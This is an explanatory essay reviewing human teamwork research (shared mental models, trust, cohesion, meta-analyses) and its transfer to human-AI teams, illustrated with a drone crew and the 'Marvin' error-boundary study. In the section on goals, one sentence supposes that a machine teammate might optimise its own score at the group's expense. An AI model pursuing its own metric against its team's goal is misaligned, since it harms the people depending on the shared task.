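# What human teamwork research offers the design of human-AI teams: shared mental models, trust and coordination

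## What is a team, and what makes human teams effective?

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of teams in which people and AI systems work on a shared task and depend on each other's work. The field borrows much of its theory from psychology. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied why some teams do better than others whose members are just as skilled, at first mainly in the armed forces and later in hospitals and businesses too. Designers of AI systems have adopted their answers, especially those about shared knowledge, trust and coordination. Some of these answers have much stronger evidence than others, even for all-human teams.

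### Teams, processes and emergent states

Most researchers define a team, with some variation, as two or more members with distinct roles who depend on one another to reach a common goal. *Teamwork in multi-person systems*, by Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, repeats a 1992 definition which adds that membership has a limited life span. Kozlowski and Bell (2013), in *Work Groups and Teams in Organizations*, add that a work team sits inside an organisation that constrains it, but they leave distinct roles out of their list of features. Roles matter a good deal in human-AI teams because an AI system rarely has the same strengths or duties as its human teammates.

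Suppose three people fly a reconnaissance drone from a ground station. The navigator plans the route and knows the height and speed limits at each target. The pilot flies the aircraft. The photographer works the camera, which gives a usable picture only if the drone passes the target at the right height and speed. The photographer therefore depends on the pilot's flying, the pilot depends on the navigator's route and limits, and the navigator has to replan if the photographer misses a shot. Interdependence is the degree to which one member's results depend on what other members do, and in this crew it is high. If each person flew a separate drone and the team's result was the total number of pictures, interdependence would fall almost to nothing, even with the same people and skills.

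By this standard, many groupings are not teams. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) excludes people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders. It also excludes a soldier's gun, helmet and map, however heavily the soldier relies on them. According to the report, an AI system can belong to a team if it is capable of interdependence and has some autonomy in carrying out its part. A human-AI team therefore has at least one person and at least one AI system with its own role. Older studies often call this a "human-autonomy team".

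Psychologists also distinguish team processes from emergent states. A team process is what members do together, such as planning, informing, monitoring and helping. An emergent state is a property that a team develops by working together, such as trust or shared knowledge. The navigator telling the pilot the height limit for the next target is a process, while the pilot's settled expectation that the navigator will do so without a reminder is a state. The usual form of this distinction comes from a framework that Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro published in 2001. In the part on interpersonal processes, which UC San Diego's *Definitions of Team Constructs* reproduces, they distinguish the activities from the states that often result from them. UC San Diego also quotes their definition of coordination, which describes an activity: "orchestrating the sequence and timing of interdependent actions".

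The difference matters in practice because an observer can log a process as people speak and act, whereas researchers have to infer a state, mostly by asking people. A machine may also carry out a process without having anything like the state that lies behind it in a person. For example, software can reliably announce height limits on time without any expectation about the pilot. The literature does not keep the terms apart. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) uses "team processes" for both, and many results described as being about processes are about states.

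### Where the research came from

Serious study of team processes began in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly with military teams, and Paris and colleagues observe that highly visible failures motivated much of the research that followed. Researchers were also puzzled by expert crews, who often coordinated while hardly speaking, each member supplying what another needed before anyone asked. This ability is more valuable under stress. Salas, Sims and Burke (2005) report in *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* that team members under stress tend to communicate less, so they have to rely on implicit coordination, which means fitting their actions together by anticipating one another's needs.

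Two naval disasters prompted a research programme on this puzzle. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark held fire against an approaching aircraft because he did not think it was a threat, and its attack killed members of his crew. In 1988 the commander of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing everyone on board. Because the errors were opposite, no simple instruction to shoot sooner or later would have prevented both. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, name these incidents as the origin of the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. The Office of Naval Research sponsored the programme, which studied training and decision aids for combat teams.

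Because of this history, much of the theory describes trained specialists with fixed roles and a clear chain of command, who work under time pressure and whose mistakes can have serious consequences. That description fits a drone crew well but fits an office worker drafting a report with an AI assistant much less well, so the same literature may be a weaker guide for designers of office software.

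### The "Big Five" model

By 2005, Salas and two colleagues had searched twenty years of literature and found more than 138 models of team effectiveness. Nearly all of them linked a team's members to its results without explaining how the members worked together. The researchers then narrowed their search to about twenty sources that did examine this, in tasks where members depended on one another. They looked for factors that an organisation could improve, grouped them by theme, and arrived at five main components, which they called the "Big Five" of teamwork. These five rest on the researchers' reading of the literature, unlike the Big Five personality traits, which psychologists derived from statistical analysis of large sets of trait ratings.

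Leadership means directing and coordinating the others' work, assigning tasks, and judging how the team is doing. Salas and colleagues stress that a team leader mostly helps the team solve its problems and seldom dictates solutions. In the drone crew, the leader would make sure all three understand the day's targets the same way, monitor weather and airspace, and make it normal for the photographer to correct the pilot. Salas and colleagues concede that most of this part of the model is based on theory, much of it adapted from research on leading individuals.

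Mutual performance monitoring means that members keep track of one another's work while doing their own, and point out mistakes. For example, the photographer sees the drone descending too early and tells the pilot. Backup behaviour means taking over some of another member's work. If a late change of targets overloads the navigator, the photographer can read out the waypoints while waiting for the next target. Backup depends on monitoring, because members have to notice an overload before they can relieve it, and it requires some knowledge of the other person's job.

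Adaptability is the ability to change the plan when conditions change. The team has to spot the signs of a change, work out what they mean, and agree on a new plan. For example, when a stretch of airspace closes, the crew reorders its targets. Team orientation, unlike the other four, is closer to an attitude. People who have it are ready to take others' behaviour and suggestions into account, and they believe the team's goals come before their own. A photographer with this attitude will give up a perfect picture so that the drone reaches the next target in time.

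Salas and colleagues argue that these components work only when supported by three coordinating mechanisms. The first is a shared mental model, which is knowledge of the task and the team that is similar enough across members for them to predict one another. The second is mutual trust, without which the photographer's remark about the descent sounds like surveillance and an offer of help sounds like an insult. The third is closed-loop communication, which takes three steps. The navigator gives a height limit, and the pilot acknowledges it and shows how they understood it. The navigator then checks that the pilot understood the message as intended, because an acknowledgement alone proves only that the pilot heard something.

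The model is a sensible checklist, and designers of machine partners use it a great deal, but as a causal theory it is largely a set of hypotheses. The paper presents the links between the model's parts as propositions for future research. It does cite a 1994 experiment in which Entin, Serfaty and Deckert found that teams trained in monitoring, adaptation and leadership performed better. But those teams also anticipated one another better and communicated better, so the experiment cannot show which of these factors improved performance. The evidence does not support the suggestion that a team that also had the mechanisms could be sure of success. The paper also limits the model to teams with high interdependence. Three people each operating their own drone, for example, would have little need to monitor one another or provide backup.

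### Reading the numbers

Most quantitative claims about teams come from meta-analyses, which collect studies of the same question, convert their results to a common scale, and average them, giving larger studies more weight. Meta-analyses often use one of two scales.

The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to +1 and shows how closely two measurements go together across teams. Knowing a team's cohesion does not help predict its performance if the correlation is 0, and predicts it exactly if the correlation is +1. Real measurements contain random error, which pulls correlations towards zero, so meta-analysts often estimate the correlation that error-free instruments would have produced, written ρ (rho). In the simplest case, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If cohesion and performance correlate at .30 and each questionnaire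 has a reliability of .80, then ρ = .30 / √(.80 × .80) = .375. Some analysts also correct for samples that cover too narrow a range of teams.

The National Research Council suggests squaring a correlation to get the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a ρ of .46 between cohesion and performance means they share about 21 percent. Put another way, about 65 in 100 of the crews in the more cohesive half would also be in the better-performing half, compared with 56 if ρ were .20 and 50 if cohesion had nothing to do with performance (assuming that both measures follow the usual bell curve). That is a useful difference, but many cohesive crews would still do badly. Verbal labels are less helpful because sources define them differently. The council counts .40 as a large correlation, while the statistician Jacob Cohen, whom it cites, reserved that word for .50.

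The standardised difference, *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If teams with a certain kind of goal outperform teams without one by a *d* of 0.80, the average team with the goal does better than about 79 percent of the teams without it.

Meta-analysts have also examined whether the effects of three much-studied factors grow with interdependence. Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011) examined goals in *The effect of goal setting on group performance*. Gully, Incalcaterra and colleagues (2002) examined team efficacy, the members' shared belief that the team can succeed, in *A meta-analysis of team-efficacy, potency, and performance*. The third factor is cohesion, the forces that hold members to the group and its task. Grote and Kozlowski (2023) tabulate the results of a 1995 meta-analysis of cohesion in *Teamwork doesn’t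 just happen*.

| Factor | Overall | Low interdependence | High interdependence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group goals of any kind | *d* = 0.56 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | Kleingeld and colleagues |
| Cohesion | ρ = .32 | ρ = .21 | ρ = .46 | Grote and Kozlowski |
| Team efficacy, original abstract | ρ = .41 | ρ = .34 | ρ = .45 | Gully and colleagues |
| Team efficacy, as later reviews quote it | ρ = .41 | ρ = .09 | ρ = .47 | National Research Council; Grote and Kozlowski |

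Cohesion shows the pattern most clearly, since its link with performance is more than twice as strong when members depend heavily on one another. A 2003 meta-analysis by Beal and colleagues found the same tendency. The usual explanation is that cohesive groups coordinate better, which helps only when the work requires coordination. Researchers have disagreed about which part of cohesion matters. A 1994 meta-analysis found that commitment to the task mattered and that members' liking for one another mattered little, whereas Beal and colleagues found that liking, commitment and pride in the group were all related to performance. The disagreement matters for human-AI teams because a person can easily be committed to a task shared with a machine, but the two cannot so easily like each other. Kozlowski and Bell also report that cohesion is more closely related to how members behave than to the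 results they achieve, and more closely to efficiency than to effectiveness.

Sources disagree about how much interdependence affects the link between a team's confidence, or team efficacy, and its performance. Reviewers often quote correlations of .09 for loosely linked teams and .47 for tightly linked ones, which make interdependence look decisive. Both the National Research Council and Grote and Kozlowski attribute these figures to Gully and colleagues, who pooled 256 results from 67 studies. Yet the abstract of that meta-analysis gives .34 and .45, and neither review explains the discrepancy. Of the hundred confident crews, the reviews' figures would put 53 in the better half if they were loosely linked and 66 if they were tightly linked, compared with 61 and 65 using the abstract's figures. The link is stronger in tightly linked teams in both versions, but the smaller contrast is safer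 to build on until the discrepancy is explained. Gully and colleagues also found that interdependence made no significant difference to the link between performance and potency, a more general confidence that the group is good at whatever it does.

Goals do not fit the pattern. Specific, difficult goals raised group performance by 0.80 standard deviations (±0.35) over vague ones, and Kleingeld and colleagues were surprised to find that neither interdependence nor task complexity altered the effect of group goals. In interdependent groups, individual goals aimed at maximising a member's own performance lowered group performance (*d* = −1.75), while individual goals aimed at maximising the member's contribution to the group raised it (*d* = 1.20). These two estimates rest on only six and four results respectively, and the positive one has a margin of ±1.03, so only their signs deserve much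 weight. A photographer paid for each perfect picture, for example, will ask for second and third passes while the remaining targets go unphotographed. A machine member that optimises its own score might do the same, though these data do not show whether it would.

Cohesion, then, matters more as team members become more interdependent, and confidence probably does too, though by an uncertain amount, but this isn't true of every aspect of teamwork. Many AI systems work with people with little mutual dependence. The system gives a recommendation, the person accepts or rejects it, and the system's own work never depends on what the person does. There is little reason to expect cohesion to be important in these cases.

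### How far the human evidence goes

Most of the figures for cohesion and efficacy are correlations, and doing well is itself likely to make a team more cohesive and confident. Pearce et al. (2002), in *Confidence at the Group Level of Analysis*, followed 71 teams charged with managing change in an American car company and found that confidence and effectiveness influenced each other over time. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also describe the link between cohesion and performance as reciprocal. These results are consistent with a real effect of confidence or cohesion, but they mean that a ρ of .41 overstates, by an unknown amount, what a manager would gain by raising confidence alone. The evidence for goals is stronger because experimenters can assign goals to groups and compare the results.

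A second difficulty is measurement. Researchers have traditionally measured team processes by asking members to report on themselves or their teammates, as the National Research Council notes, and when the same members also rate performance, one rating can bias the other. If the drone crew were asked about its communication an hour after learning that it had photographed every target, the members would likely remember the communication as good. If they also rated their performance, the same good mood would raise both ratings. The correction that turns *r* into ρ accounts for random error but doesn't remove this shared bias, and its division enlarges the bias along with everything else. Outside raters and automatic records of performance help, but many studies lack them.

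Although the 2001 framework was popular, Mathieu, Luciano and colleagues (2020) knew of no validated questionnaire for it with several items per process until they built one, which they present in *The Development and Construct Validity of a Team Processes Survey Measure*. Their instrument is still a survey, and researchers also tend to measure a process only once, although by definition a process unfolds over time. The drone crew's communication in the first ten minutes may be very different from its communication after a missed target, and a single questionnaire at the end does not separate the two. Kozlowski and Bell complain that the field has largely neglected time outside theories of team development.

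Many experimental teams consist of students who have only just met and will not meet again. Kozlowski and Bell point out that laboratory tasks for small groups often just combine individual contributions, so members have little need to interact. Kleingeld and colleagues found a striking lack of recent field studies of group goals in organisations. The groups in better controlled studies may therefore be less like working crews. That limits how well the findings apply to human-AI teams, but the student groups are still relevant because a person and an AI system often start as strangers too, and some never work together for longer than a student group does.

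Still, teamwork is positively linked to performance across military, business and medical teams, and with different measures. The National Research Council cites a 2008 meta-analysis in which the processes of the 2001 framework mostly correlated with performance at .25 to somewhat above .30. A designer can conclude from this that good teams usually monitor, inform and plan well, but correlations are a poor guide to how much a given team would improve if it did more of these things.

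### What it would take for a finding to carry over

Lyons and colleagues reviewed research on human teams and expected its main ideas to apply to human-autonomy teams as well. That is reasonable, but "apply" can mean at least three things, and a finding may apply in one sense but not another.

One test is whether more confident drone crews still take more usable pictures when software replaces the pilot. Quite possibly they do, if only because the navigator and photographer grow confident when the software flies well. In that case, confidence would still correlate with the number of usable pictures, even though it contributed nothing to them.

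Another test is whether the mechanism still works when one member is a program. Among people, team efficacy is supposed to work by leading members to accept harder goals, try harder and persist after setbacks. A program that flies the same way whatever its crewmates believe cannot respond to confidence like that, so any benefit has to come through the two human members. Some mechanisms may change for the better. Salas and colleagues note that people withhold information when they fear it will make them look incompetent. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may speak up more freely with an autonomous system because it does not judge them. If so, this barrier to sharing information would be lower in mixed crews than in human ones, and a remedy aimed at it would help less.

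The remaining test is whether a remedy that improved human teams also improves human-AI teams. Leaders of human teams can raise confidence by arranging early successes or by persuasion. With a software pilot, the same measures might make the two people work harder, or might lead them to stop checking a pilot that sometimes errs. A remedy can also work for a different reason than it did in human teams. Reading back the height limit might help a crew with a software pilot because it catches garbled messages, whether or not the program understands what "limit" means.

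Designers most need to know the remedy, because designing a system is an intervention and a correlation does not show what an intervention will do. But they also need to know the mechanism to predict whether a remedy that worked with one machine will work with another, because machine partners differ from one another at least as much as they differ from people.

The case for transferring findings from human teams to human-AI teams rests on experiments with three kinds of partner. Scripted agents follow rules that researchers wrote in advance. Cognitive-model agents, which run a hand-built simulation of human steps such as remembering and attending, are grouped with them here because they too can do only what their builders provided for. Experiments with such agents are clean because the researcher knows exactly what the machine will do. Some of these agents replace one member of an otherwise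 human crew, but if a crew with a scripted pilot coordinates badly, the script may be the cause.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn by trial and error, keeping whatever behaviour earns a higher score. They can become extremely skilled and find ways of coordinating that no designer thought of. They may have no language for explaining a manoeuvre to the photographer, and their habits depend on the partners they practised with, which may have been copies of themselves.

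Language-model agents run on models trained on very large amounts of text, and they can use software tools as well as converse. They can take part in closed-loop communication in ordinary words, state a plan, ask a question and offer help, while a scripted agent can do these things only where its programmers foresaw the need. These abilities make language-model agents seem far more like the teammates studied in research on human teams, but they also make the resemblance harder to interpret. A fluent read-back of the height limit is good evidence that a human pilot has understood it, but weaker evidence that a language model will keep to it.

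## What is a shared mental model, and how does it help a human team?

A human pilot who understands a height limit can explain what it is for, notice that the drone has sunk below it, and foresee that the next picture will be useless. The knowledge behind these abilities is a mental model. In the mid-1980s, Rouse and Morris defined a mental model by what it lets someone do with a system: describe its purpose and form, explain how it works and why it is in its present state, and predict what it will do next. A mental model includes the connections between facts as well as the facts themselves, so two pilots who know the same facts about an aircraft may still expect different things of it if one links fuel to speed and the other to height.

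Cannon-Bowers and Salas applied the idea to teams in 1990 to explain how expert crews coordinated while hardly speaking. The account they published with Converse in 1993 became the standard one. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) quotes the definition of shared mental models as knowledge structures that let members "form accurate explanations and expectations for the task" and, as a result, coordinate their actions and adapt to the task and to one another. If the navigator and the photographer both expect the pilot to slow down before a target, the navigator leaves room for it in the route and the photographer gets the camera ready without anyone having to ask.

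The 1993 account lists four things that team members should understand alike. The first is the equipment, such as what the camera can do and how the aircraft handles. The second is the task, including its procedures and the complications that weather or airspace may bring. The third is how members interact, meaning who is responsible for what and who tells whom. The fourth is one another's skills and habits, for instance that the navigator goes quiet when overloaded. Most experimenters have since merged the first two into "taskwork" and the last two into "teamwork". Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, object that knowing how members should communicate is not the same as knowing where the expertise lies. They also add a fifth item, which is when each piece of work has to be done. The objection is reasonable, but nearly all the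 evidence comes from studies that use the coarser division.

### Agreeing and being right

Team members with different jobs need their mental models to overlap enough to predict one another where their jobs meet, but shared models need not be identical. The photographer needs to know that a tight turn will swing the camera off the target, but doesn't need to know how to fly one. Complete overlap would waste time that each member could spend on a speciality.

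A shared mental model can still be wrong. Similarity is how closely members' models match one another, while accuracy is how closely they match a correct model, usually an expert's. Suppose all three members believe the mission calls for photographing as many targets as possible, when the commander wants one excellent picture of a bridge. They will work together smoothly but bring back the wrong pictures. If every member's model matched the expert's perfectly, the models would also match one another, but the reverse isn't true. Many tasks also allow more than one good approach, so two members can disagree and both be right.

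### From ratings to networks

Researchers usually measure mental models by asking team members how closely pairs of concepts are related. In *Team mental models and team performance*, Lim and Klein (2006) gave soldiers 14 statements about taskwork, such as "Team members understand the battlefield situation", and had them rate all 91 pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The soldiers did the same with 14 statements about teamwork.

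A program called Pathfinder then turns each person's ratings into a network. It treats the ratings as distances, with closely related concepts closer together, and keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. If one member's ratings put altitude 1 unit from speed, speed 3 units from fuel, and altitude 5 units from fuel, Pathfinder drops the direct link between altitude and fuel because the route through speed is only 1 + 3 = 4 units long. The remaining links are the connections that matter most to that person.

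The similarity of two networks is the number of links they have in common, *c*, divided by the number of different links that appear in either of them. If *T* is the total number of links in both networks, the formula is *c* / (*T* − *c*), where the subtraction stops common links from counting twice. Take two crew members, A and B, and an expert, who have each rated altitude, speed, fuel and threat (the danger from the ground):

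| Link | A | B | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| altitude–speed | yes | yes | yes |
| speed–fuel | yes | yes | no |
| threat–altitude | yes | no | yes |
| threat–speed | no | yes | no |
| altitude–fuel | no | no | yes |

A and B have three links each and two in common, so their similarity is 2 / (6 − 2) = 0.5. They may surprise each other where their networks differ. When a threat appears, A thinks of climbing and B of speeding up. Only one of their two shared links is correct, because the expert's network has no link between speed and fuel. The expert may still connect the two through altitude. If fuel runs low, A and B will both slow down without discussing it, while the expert would change height. This shared error raises their similarity score as much as the correct link does, but it lowers their accuracy scores, which compare each network with the expert's. A's similarity to the expert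 is 2 / (6 − 2) = 0.5 and B's is 1 / (6 − 1) = 0.2, so the team's accuracy is their average, 0.35.

For larger teams, researchers average the similarity of all pairs, which can hide large differences between members. Lim and Klein report the scores of one team of eight. The average similarity was 0.27, but individual pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and one soldier averaged only 0.15 with the other seven. A trainer would want to know about that soldier but couldn't identify him from the team's average.

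Agreement in real teams is also low. In the teams Lim and Klein studied, the average similarity between members' mental models was 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork, and most teams were within 0.04 of that. Even the three army captains who served as experts had a similarity of only 0.71 on taskwork and 0.59 on teamwork. Correlations from such data compare teams that agree on little with teams that agree on slightly more, so they can't show what would happen if a team agreed on nearly everything.

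The method also misses a member's own way of dividing up the task, because the researcher picks the concepts. Nor do the ratings show how one concept affects another. Someone who thinks climbing slows the aircraft and someone who thinks it lets the aircraft go faster would both rate altitude and speed as closely related, so they would count as agreeing while predicting opposite things. Causal maps avoid this by asking whether one concept raises or lowers another, and concept maps ask members to put actions in order. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* reviews three earlier comparisons that found little agreement among the measures they tried, yet researchers often treat these techniques as interchangeable. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies, they found that every kind of measure was linked to performance, but only those that captured how members organise their knowledge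 were linked to team process.

A quicker option is to ask members to rate how similarly they see things. Van Rensburg and colleagues favour such scales because any team can complete one in minutes, but concede that members can misjudge how much they agree. They also cite a study in which perceived agreement was associated with a team's viability (its capacity to keep working together), while actual agreement was associated with performance. Researchers using any of these techniques look for team cognition in individual members' heads, whereas a rival school holds that it lies in how members interact.

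### Student pilots and Singaporean soldiers

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), by Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, is the best-known test of how similar models help a team. In the study, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a computer flight-combat simulation. Working alone, each student rated pairs of concepts about the task and about the team, and the researchers calculated how similar the two partners' ratings were. Pairs with more similar models of either kind went on to work together and perform better.

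Team process, which here covered coordination, cooperation and communication, fully mediated the effect. Once the analysis held process constant, similarity did not help predict performance any further. This is what the theory predicts, since shared knowledge can improve performance only by changing what the partners do. But with only 56 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect. The experimenters also did not assign similar models to some pairs and different ones to others, so similarity may not have caused the better performance. Two quick learners, for example, might understand the game in much the same way and also fly well because they both learn quickly.

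Mathieu, Heffner and Goodwin (2005), in *Scaling The Quality Of Teammates' Mental Models*, ran a follow-up with 70 undergraduate teams on a flight simulator. Teams with similar task models again performed better, but this time team process accounted for only part of the link. Similar teamwork models had no straightforward relationship with process or performance. They helped only when they were also of high quality, which the researchers judged against the models of several experts.

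Lim and Klein studied the question in the field, with 71 combat teams in the Singapore army. Each team had seven or eight conscripts whom the army had assigned at random and trained in the same way. The soldiers completed their ratings ten weeks after the teams formed. Three weeks later, each team completed a jungle circuit of military tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured, while assessors scored its efficiency and the quality of its work. The assessors were not members of the teams, so the scores are free of self-rating bias.

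Performance correlated at .29 with taskwork similarity and .42 with taskwork accuracy. For teamwork, the correlations were .21 for similarity and .23 for accuracy. When the analysis allows for differences between battalions and considers both taskwork scores together, similarity has the larger standardised weight, at .32 against .19 for accuracy. These two scores correlate at .57, so 71 teams are too few to show which matters more. In the same kind of analysis, teamwork similarity fell just short of statistical significance.

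These results conflict with the 2005 study on one point. Lim and Klein expected similarity to help more in teams whose models were accurate, and found no sign of it. They correctly note that such effects are hard to detect, but there is still little evidence that agreement helps only when members are right. They also contrast their "direct" link between similarity and performance with the full mediation found in the 2000 study. This contrast is weaker than it seems, because Lim and Klein did not measure team process and so could not check whether similarity improved performance through it.

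### Dividing knowledge instead of sharing it

The photographer knows which kinds of haze ruin a picture. The pilot doesn't need to learn this, as long as the pilot knows whom to ask and believes the answer. A team has transactive memory when its members know different things and know who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea in 1987, and in the mid-1990s Moreland and colleagues used it to explain why teams that trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained separately. Knowing who the expert is lets a team make good use of the expert's knowledge, but doesn't ensure that it will.

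Many studies measure transactive memory with a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. It covers whether members have specialised knowledge, find one another credible and coordinate well. Coordination is itself a team process, so scores on the questionnaire will correlate with team process partly because they measure some of it. The pooled results in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010) partly support this. Global measures of transactive memory correlated with team process at .68 and with performance at .47, compared with .55 and .35 for measures of specialisation alone. A sizeable link remains without the coordination questions, but the global figures probably overstate it.

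### What the pooled studies show

That meta-analysis covered 65 studies and 3,738 teams, and grouped shared mental models and transactive memory as team cognition. In 2017 the same two researchers and three others expanded the collection to 128 studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues). The figures below are corrected correlations (ρ).

| Relationship | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010 | Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2017 |
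|---|---|---|
| Team cognition and performance | .38 | .35 |
| Shared mental models and performance | .32 | .39 |
| Transactive memory and performance | .44 | .29 |
| Shared mental models and team process | .29 | .32 |
| Transactive memory and team process | .62 | .44 |

The overall correlation between team cognition and performance barely changed. With a correlation of .38, about 62 in 100 of the teams in the better half for team cognition would also be in the better half for performance. The correlation was higher when someone judged the team's performance (.44) than when researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score (.31), and the lower figure is safer to rely on. Team cognition also helps explain performance beyond the factors psychologists had studied before. In the 2010 analysis, cohesion and team process together accounted for 11.6 percent of the variation in performance,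 and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent. In the update, the gain was 5 points instead of 6.8.

However, transactive memory had the stronger link with performance in 2010, while shared mental models had the stronger link by 2017. If the older results stayed in the pool unaltered, the newer ones must average roughly .19 for transactive memory, down from .44, and .45 for shared mental models, up from .32. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that modern teams are more specialised and spread out, and so depend more on a common understanding of the task. That is possible, but the swing seems too large for a few years of change in working life to explain alone. They also acknowledge that the type of cognition is confounded with how researchers measure it. Neither ranking deserves enough confidence to guide a designer's choice between the two.

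Theorists devised the concept of shared mental models to explain how crews act together under time pressure, but a 2010 result fits the theory poorly. Similar or accurate models were less closely linked to performance in such action teams (.25) than in decision-making teams (.40) or project teams (.52). The link was also weaker at high interdependence (.28) than at moderate interdependence (.38), the reverse of the pattern for cohesion. The result for team process was closer to what the theory predicts, with a correlation of .33 in action teams and .15 in decision-making teams. Similar models may help action crews coordinate, while their success may depend more on an enemy, the weather or the equipment.

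In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) examined more systematically when team cognition matters. They expected it to matter most in teams with little else to hold them together, and tested this on 107 studies of 7,778 teams. The overall correlation between team cognition and performance was ρ = .35. Some comparisons matched their prediction. The correlation was stronger in teams of mixed gender, age or ethnicity than in uniform ones (.42 against .32), in teams that relied heavily on outsiders (.41 against .32), and in teams without a clear chain of command (.35 against .28).

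The link was weaker in dispersed teams. It was .22 when members worked at different times and .36 when they worked at the same time. It was also weaker when they worked in different places (.27), or in the same place but through computers (.23), than when they worked side by side (.35). This was unexpected, because colleagues who never meet cannot correct misunderstandings in passing and so should depend more on a shared model. One explanation is that anticipating a teammate's next move helps mainly when both are acting at once. If the photographer analysed the pictures a day after the flight, knowing the pilot's habits would save no time in the air.

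The findings on dispersion contradict the hypothesis, but they held up best. Dispersion still made a difference after Niler and colleagues allowed for the type of cognition and how researchers had measured it. Social mix and chain of command no longer did, and reliance on outsiders fell short of significance. However, the estimate for teams dispersed in time comes from six results, and the one for teams dispersed in space from only three. How long a team had been together made no reliable difference. The correlation was .31 for teams that had existed for hours and .30 for those that had existed for years, which offers some reassurance about the experiments on students who have just met.

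### When the situation changes

The evidence that shared mental models help teams is weakest for adapting to changed conditions, even though such adaptation is part of the definition of a shared mental model. In the meta-analysis *Team adaptation in context*, Christian, Christian and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of only .13 between mental models and adaptive performance. Of 100 crews with better mental models than most, about 54 would adapt better than most, hardly more than the 50 expected by chance. The correlations were higher for transactive memory (.30) and for team actions such as forming a new plan (.24) and coordinating (.30).

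A likely reason is that a mental model describes the situation in which the members learned it. If a stretch of airspace closes, three people who all expect the old route will all be wrong, and their agreement may delay anyone questioning it. Knowing to ask the navigator about airspace remains useful whatever the new route is. These are only correlations, but for a crew that often faces surprises, they give more support to practising replanning and learning who knows what than to training everyone in the same model of the task.

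## Can a person and an AI system share a mental model?

Suppose software replaces the pilot in the drone crew. Whether the crew still shares a mental model then depends on three things: whether the navigator and the photographer have a model of the software, especially of where it goes wrong; whether the software has a model of them, for instance that the navigator goes quiet when overloaded; and whether the software's model of the task matches theirs. In a human crew these tend to develop together, because people who train together learn the task and one another at the same time. With a machine, any of them can exist without the others. For example, the photographer may know exactly when the software flies too low even though the software has no information about the photographer.

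In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), Andrews, Lilly and colleagues reviewed research on human teams and proposed a conceptual model for applying that research to human-AI teams. They use "AI" to mean everything from fixed rule-based programs to systems that learn. They found it unclear how the concept of a shared mental model changes when one team member is a machine, under what conditions such models form, and how to quantify them. They also found that much of the relevant AI research uses different terms, and concluded that inconsistent terminology and a lack of effective measures are hindering the concept's development.

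### What "sharing" can mean

A scripted pilot contains rules and a table of heights. A pilot trained by reinforcement learning contains a very large set of numbers that turn sensor readings into control movements, and none of them has to represent "height limit". A language model consists of numbers too, but it also works from the text it is given. A researcher could ask it to rate the same concepts as the navigator and compare the networks built from their ratings. But the model's ratings would only be more text, and even if they matched the navigator's perfectly, the model might not fly accordingly.

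*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by distinguishing between human mental models, machine representations and observable compatibility of action. Compatibility of action requires no claim about what happens inside the machine. On this view, a person and an AI system share a model to the extent that, where their jobs meet, each acts as the other's plans assume. This keeps the predictive part of the usual definition but drops the requirement that the knowledge have a similar form.

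A drawback of the looser definition is that two partners can act compatibly for different reasons. The navigator may want the drone to stay high over a town to spare the residents the noise, while the software keeps it high because its obstacle map contains tall buildings. They will agree until the drone reaches a village of bungalows, where the software will descend despite the noise. Human partners can also agree by accident, but they can usually discover this by asking each other for their reasons.

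### Learning where the system errs

A person who works from a machine's recommendations benefits most from knowing when those recommendations will be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between a system's right and wrong answers its error boundary. Formally, it is a function that returns "true" for each case the system gets right and "false" for each case it gets wrong. The person's mental model is an estimate of that function, based on the features the person can see, which may not be the features the system uses.

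Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. If Marvin is right 80 percent of the time, accepting everything earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, the same as accepting nothing. The right answers were random, so workers couldn't get better at inspection and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

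On average, the workers did learn when Marvin was wrong, though sometimes indirectly. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about small circles. The worker first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to distrust it on those too, and then made the mistake again on a red one. After that, the worker stopped accepting Marvin's recommendation on any small circle.

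Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules. But with the number of visible features held constant, workers did better when more features defined the failing objects, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to the errors being more specific.

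The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered at least as much. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on others, the share of workers making the right choice rose as the game went on. When it failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted and 15 percent of those that did not, that share stayed close to half. In the drone crew, the photographer can plan around a software pilot that always flies too low over water, but can learn little about when to expect the error if the pilot occasionally flies too low anywhere.

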